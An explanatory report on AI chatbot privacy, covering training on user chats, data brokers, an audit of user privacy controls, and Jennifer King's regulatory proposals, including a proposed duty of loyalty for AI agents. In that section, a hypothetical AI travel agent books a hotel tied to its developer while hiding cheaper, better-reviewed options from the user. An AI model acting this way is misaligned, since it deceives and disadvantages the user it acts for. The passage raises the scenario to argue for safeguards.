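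*AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026) describes two disputes from that autumn that had made scientists worry about it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year working with a mathematician at Anthropic on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. On 7 September 2026 he announced their progress. The next day OpenAI said its AI agents had solved the problem. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI might have trained on information that he and his collaborators had typed into its tools. OpenAI denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had access to the work before it became public.

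On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system by finding CRISPR-like repeated DNA near certain enzymes. A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he and his colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude. He saw clear overlaps, but said he had no proof that Anthropic had used the material. Anthropic replied that it had not known of earlier research describing the same finding, and that Claude's contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belonged to a larger system.

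According to 张, Anthropic also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. As a general statement, that would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which have allowed such training by default since September 2025. The company may have meant only the model or the conversations in this dispute.

The two scientists have shown only overlap and opportunity, and there are other explanations. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, argues that AI agents can make such discoveries from published knowledge alone, and that scientists should expect this to happen repeatedly. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it, which would not require chat data either. For the chats to be responsible, the company would have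 had to select them for training, and the ideas would have had to survive the filtering and influence the model. This seems less likely than either alternative, but only the companies have the records that could rule it out.

Scientists can also lose control of an idea when someone else puts it in a chat, for example if a reviewer uploads a confidential grant application. Some funders, including Wellcome, have banned such uploads. The practice may be fairly common for journal manuscripts. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that in a study of scientists using a free research version of ChatGPT, more than a quarter used AI to assess manuscripts.

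The same study shows that a company can learn from chats without training on them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists for OpenAI. They sorted the messages by task and found that scientists often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. More than two-thirds used it to generate or refine ideas. The researchers had software classify the messages instead of reading each one. This protected the scientists' privacy, but critics said it also meant that nobody could check the classifications by hand. The study confirms that many scientists' chats contain their ideas, but it is not evidence that OpenAI collects individual ideas.

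### Patient records and data brokers

King made two claims about Epic to Healthcare Brew, both concerning data that patients never typed into a chatbot. The stronger claim is that Epic sells anonymised patient records, which is based on her colleague's first-hand account of a purchase. But King was relaying that account, and it doesn't establish what patients or hospitals had agreed to. She was less sure how widely Epic trains its language model on such records. Neither claim is enough to show that Epic did anything improper.

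In 2026 California began requiring data brokers on its public register to report whether they sell data to generative AI companies, and King told Healthcare Brew that about 30 had said they do. The brokers report this themselves, so the true number could be higher. King has good reason to doubt their reports. According to Stanford HAI, she told the radio programme *Marketplace* in August 2026 that only a minority of registered brokers were obeying California's data deletion law.

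These brokers sell information about people to AI companies, whereas in the recipe example, information about a user leaves an AI company and eventually reaches an insurer. A developer could therefore have data about someone who has never used a chatbot. King's count does not show what the brokers sold, or whether developers used it to train models or to learn more about particular customers.

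## What does King want users, companies and lawmakers to do?

According to ABC News's paraphrase, King advised *Good Morning America* viewers in September 2026 to remove personal details from sensitive files before uploading them, use temporary chats, opt out of training if the company lets them, and check regularly for changes in privacy policies. She had been gloomier in March, when she told ZDNET that "you just can't control where the information goes" for an article urging readers to stop telling AI their secrets. Briefly's *Stop telling AI your secrets* includes the same quotation.

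### Uploading a blood test

Suppose a ChatGPT user has a blood test that shows high blood sugar, and she uploads the PDF to ask what it means.

| King's tip | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the file | OpenAI doesn't get her name, date of birth or patient number from the file | Her results, which OpenAI can still connect to her account if she has signed in |
| Use a temporary chat | The chat stays out of her history and ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI doesn't train on it | A copy that OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days for safety purposes |
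| Opt out of training | OpenAI doesn't train on her new chats | Her earlier chats, and anything that stays in her history |
| Review policies | She may notice a new default in time to change her settings | Whatever the company has already collected or used |

Redaction is the only one of these steps that doesn't depend on OpenAI keeping its word. ABC's paraphrase, that companies "may use less of" temporary chats for training, is weaker than OpenAI's promise in *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* not to train on these chats at all while they remain temporary. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and her usual training setting applies. If she uses a customised version of ChatGPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

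Even if she has opted out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if she clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. She could easily miss this exception. Christakis (2026) compared five chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and found that at least two services let a single click override the opt-out. Opting out also removes only one of the four reasons OpenAI gives for letting staff and contractors read chats. They may still read hers to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, or handle a legal matter.

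### Why she thinks caution is not enough

A user who follows all four tips has still told OpenAI about her blood sugar. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use, which might rule out the upload. Christakis, citing the European Data Protection Board, objects that such warnings risk shifting responsibility onto users while companies keep designing products that invite disclosure.

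In her November 2025 testimony to Congress, which Stanford HAI published, King similarly argued that people want to use chatbots for purposes that should be free of commercial pressure, such as mental health support, but that the companies behind them have no professional duty to put users first. In their 2024 white paper, *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, King and Meinhardt also argued that mass data collection harms society as a whole, and that individuals cannot solve this by exercising their own rights.

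King's advice also assumes that users have the settings they need. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) checked this in October 2026. The researchers started with 22 companies: the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies, and xAI and DeepSeek. Eighteen of these offered the public a total of 30 AI assistants and agent-building tools. The researchers used an AI model to find each product's policies and help pages, checked the pages themselves, and recorded 788 settings and actions that let someone limit what the product does.

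| What the user can do | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Stop the product keeping what they submit, for example with a temporary chat | 19 of 30 |
| Opt out of training | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

The denominators differ because some controls do not apply to every product. Rijo's *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (2026) correctly reports the advertising figure in its headline. The other 15 products don't necessarily sell or share data, since a company that does neither may see no need for an opt-out. Similarly, products without a training opt-out may not train on user data, especially as the sample includes tools for developers and businesses. This is less likely to explain a missing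 opt-out from human review, because Christakis found that all five chatbot companies he studied reserve the right to have people read conversations.

The audit covers what companies document. The researchers did not test whether the settings work, and they may have missed some settings that appear only after a user logs in. But they found that companies state the default for only 40% of the settings and actions, so a user who reads the documentation often can't tell whether she needs to change anything.

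### Opt-in training

King wants companies to leave training on users' data off unless the user turns it on. She asked Congress for this in 2025, and the 2024 Stanford HAI white paper recommended the same change for data collection in general. When she put it on her "wish list" for Healthcare Brew, she added that she was "always wary of forcing it on the user" in a way that demands a lot of thought.

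Her worry is compatible with the proposal. Under an opt-in rule, a person who never opens the settings contributes no data to training and has no decision to make. People are burdened when a company interrupts them to ask for consent, perhaps repeatedly, as websites do with cookie banners. The white paper suggested tools and intermediaries that would exercise people's choices for them. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data, already works this way. Kochar and colleagues report that California will require every browser to include it from 2027. But under California law, the signal opts users out of the sale and sharing of their data, and a company can train its own model on a chat without doing either.

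Companies could lose a lot of training data under an opt-in rule. OpenAI says ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations. If users refused as often as iPhone users reportedly refuse app tracking, companies would lose most of the chats they can now use. The effect on the models could be much smaller, because OpenAI needed only a small share of its chats for earlier models, and a company could get a small sample from the users who agree. Those users might not be typical, however, which gives some support to Microsoft's argument that it needs conversations from many languages and cultures.

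OpenAI already has an opt-in rule for developers who use its API, the interface for building ChatGPT's models into other software. Since March 2023, it has trained on the data they send through the API only if they opt in, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. OpenAI can therefore run a service on those terms, though perhaps only because it can train on consumers' chats instead.

OpenAI also says it needs logs of API use to enforce its policies and limit harmful uses. That is a good reason to keep some data for a while, but those purposes don't require training on it. OpenAI already keeps temporary chats for a limited time without training on them. Christakis recommends giving users separate controls for training, analytics and safety. OpenAI's objection would be stronger if King had proposed making companies delete chats immediately, but King did not.

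### Her proposals to Congress

In her testimony, King also asked for baseline requirements for chatbots' privacy, security and safety, comparing them with cars and food, which have to meet safety standards. These requirements could include nudges towards healthier behaviour and limits on the length and frequency of chats, though she didn't suggest specific limits. A time limit might help someone who talks to a chatbot for hours, but it would do little for privacy in the blood test example, where the disclosure comes in the first message. It could also cut off people who are getting useful help.

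Under King's proposals on training data, developers would have to say in detail where their data comes from and document what they do to reduce the personal information in it. Before training on chats, they would have to remove personal information and, by default, drop whole conversations on sensitive subjects such as health. Every platform would have to offer temporary chats.

Sensitive chats are hard to recognise, as King's own breast cancer example shows. If the developer drops the whole chat, it doesn't have to find every revealing sentence, but software still has to identify the subject. If the software wrongly drops a student's essay, the student loses nothing, so a developer could set it to drop anything doubtful. However, the model might get worse at answering health questions if it never learned from real ones.

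Under Christakis's proposed "Sealed Mode", a user would choose a clearly labelled space for health and well-being. The company would not train on chats there or use them for advertising, and it would minimise human review and use encryption to restrict its own access. The company would not have to guess a chat's subject, but the mode would protect only people who remembered to choose it. King's version would also protect people who forgot, as far as the filter worked.

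King also wants developers to honour requests to delete personal information from training data, though she conceded that this could take a lot of resources. She did not ask them to delete information from finished models, which is harder still. Researchers at the University of North Carolina could still retrieve "deleted" information from models much smaller than ChatGPT's, according to Tech.co's *Why Deleting Your Sensitive Data From ChatGPT May Be Extremely Hard*.

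Deletion also conflicts somewhat with removing identifiers, since OpenAI does not promise to delete chats that it has already de-identified and separated from an account. The more thoroughly a company separates chats from accounts, the harder it is to find one person's chats when she asks for their deletion. Removing sensitive chats before training would avoid this problem for those chats, and is probably the more useful of the two proposals.

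Finally, King asked for safety metrics and a way to check them. She cited two California laws as partial models. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. That count doesn't show whether the users needed the referrals. The CCPA requires companies to publish how many privacy requests they receive and fulfil. King wanted Congress to go further and have developers collect users' own reports of harm in standard categories and publish them.

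She also proposed giving vetted researchers more access to chatbot training data. Outsiders could then check what they now have to take on trust, but more people would read private conversations. OpenAI says it limits access to authorised people who need it for one of its four purposes, logs what they do and requires privacy training. Researchers could work under similar rules, and they would see less if companies had already removed the sensitive chats. But to check how well a filter had removed them, researchers would have to look at the ones it missed. Software could do some of the reading, as in OpenAI's study of scientists' messages, but its mistakes would then be hard to spot. In her testimony, King does not say how she would protect the people in the data, beyond vetting the researchers.

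### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

By August 2026, King was also concerned with what AI agents do on a user's behalf. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) imagine a travel agent program that books an expensive hotel affiliated with the company behind the program, without telling the user about cheaper hotels with better reviews. She gets a room, so she may never suspect that anything went wrong.

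Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their real example. In April 2025 it introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it made this part of "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. They argue that Amazon has an incentive to collect data on what customers buy from its competitors and to steer them towards its advertising partners, but they do not present evidence that it does either.

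They propose a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, for the companies that develop and deploy agents. The duty would have four parts:

- The companies would disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- They would not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use the data only to carry out the user's instructions unless she gave informed consent to something else, such as advertising or training.
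- They would get the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. Existing agency law would probably not impose the duty, because it treats software as a tool. An agency relationship also requires more direct control than a user has over the company behind the software. They therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance that already have similar duties. This would keep the first version manageable, but it might not cover the hotel or Amazon.

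*Designing Loyalty* places the duty on developers and deployers, but these may be several different companies. *AI Agents are not ready* says that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users shape an agent's behaviour, so no single party can ensure its loyalty. Kolt (2026), who also draws on agency law, warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Even a company that wanted to comply might be unable to tell why its agent chose a particular hotel.

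The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* answers that if companies can't ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them. This is a good reply to a company that pleads ignorance about its own agent, but it doesn't settle which of several companies should pay when an agent misbehaves. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital credentials that would let a bank or shop check whom an agent represents, which company controls it and what the user has authorised it to do. These would help identify the responsible company, but they wouldn't help show that the agent had favoured a partner. The brief also recommends that companies report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, since users often won't notice disloyalty and may lose too little to sue.

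### What the law had adopted by December 2026

Congress appears to have enacted none of these proposals by December 2026. In August, Axios reported that few rules directly governed how AI companies could use what people told chatbots. Kochar and colleagues wrote that autumn that the United States had no legal framework for AI agents and that most states still lacked a comprehensive privacy law.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August, came closest to the duty of loyalty. It would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would prohibit agents from benefiting the provider "to the detriment of the user". It would also direct the government's standards institute to develop credentials for agents, though Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft wouldn't require companies to use them.

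State laws did part of what King wanted. California already had the two reporting requirements she cited when she testified, and they served as models for her proposals. Californians could also ask companies to delete personal data, but that right was narrower than the one she sought, which was to have the data removed from training sets. Most state AI laws dealt with particular uses, such as deepfakes or chatbot disclosures. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with one that mainly requires transparency and gives consumers limited rights over automated decisions.

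The Federal Trade Commission could act without a new law, because it can already prohibit unfair or deceptive practices. Its 2024 AI cases concerned companies that had exaggerated what their products could do or how much money customers would make. Under its endorsement guidelines, companies should disclose connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory cover an AI agent that recommends a business partner's hotel, but they don't know whether regulators will enforce them.
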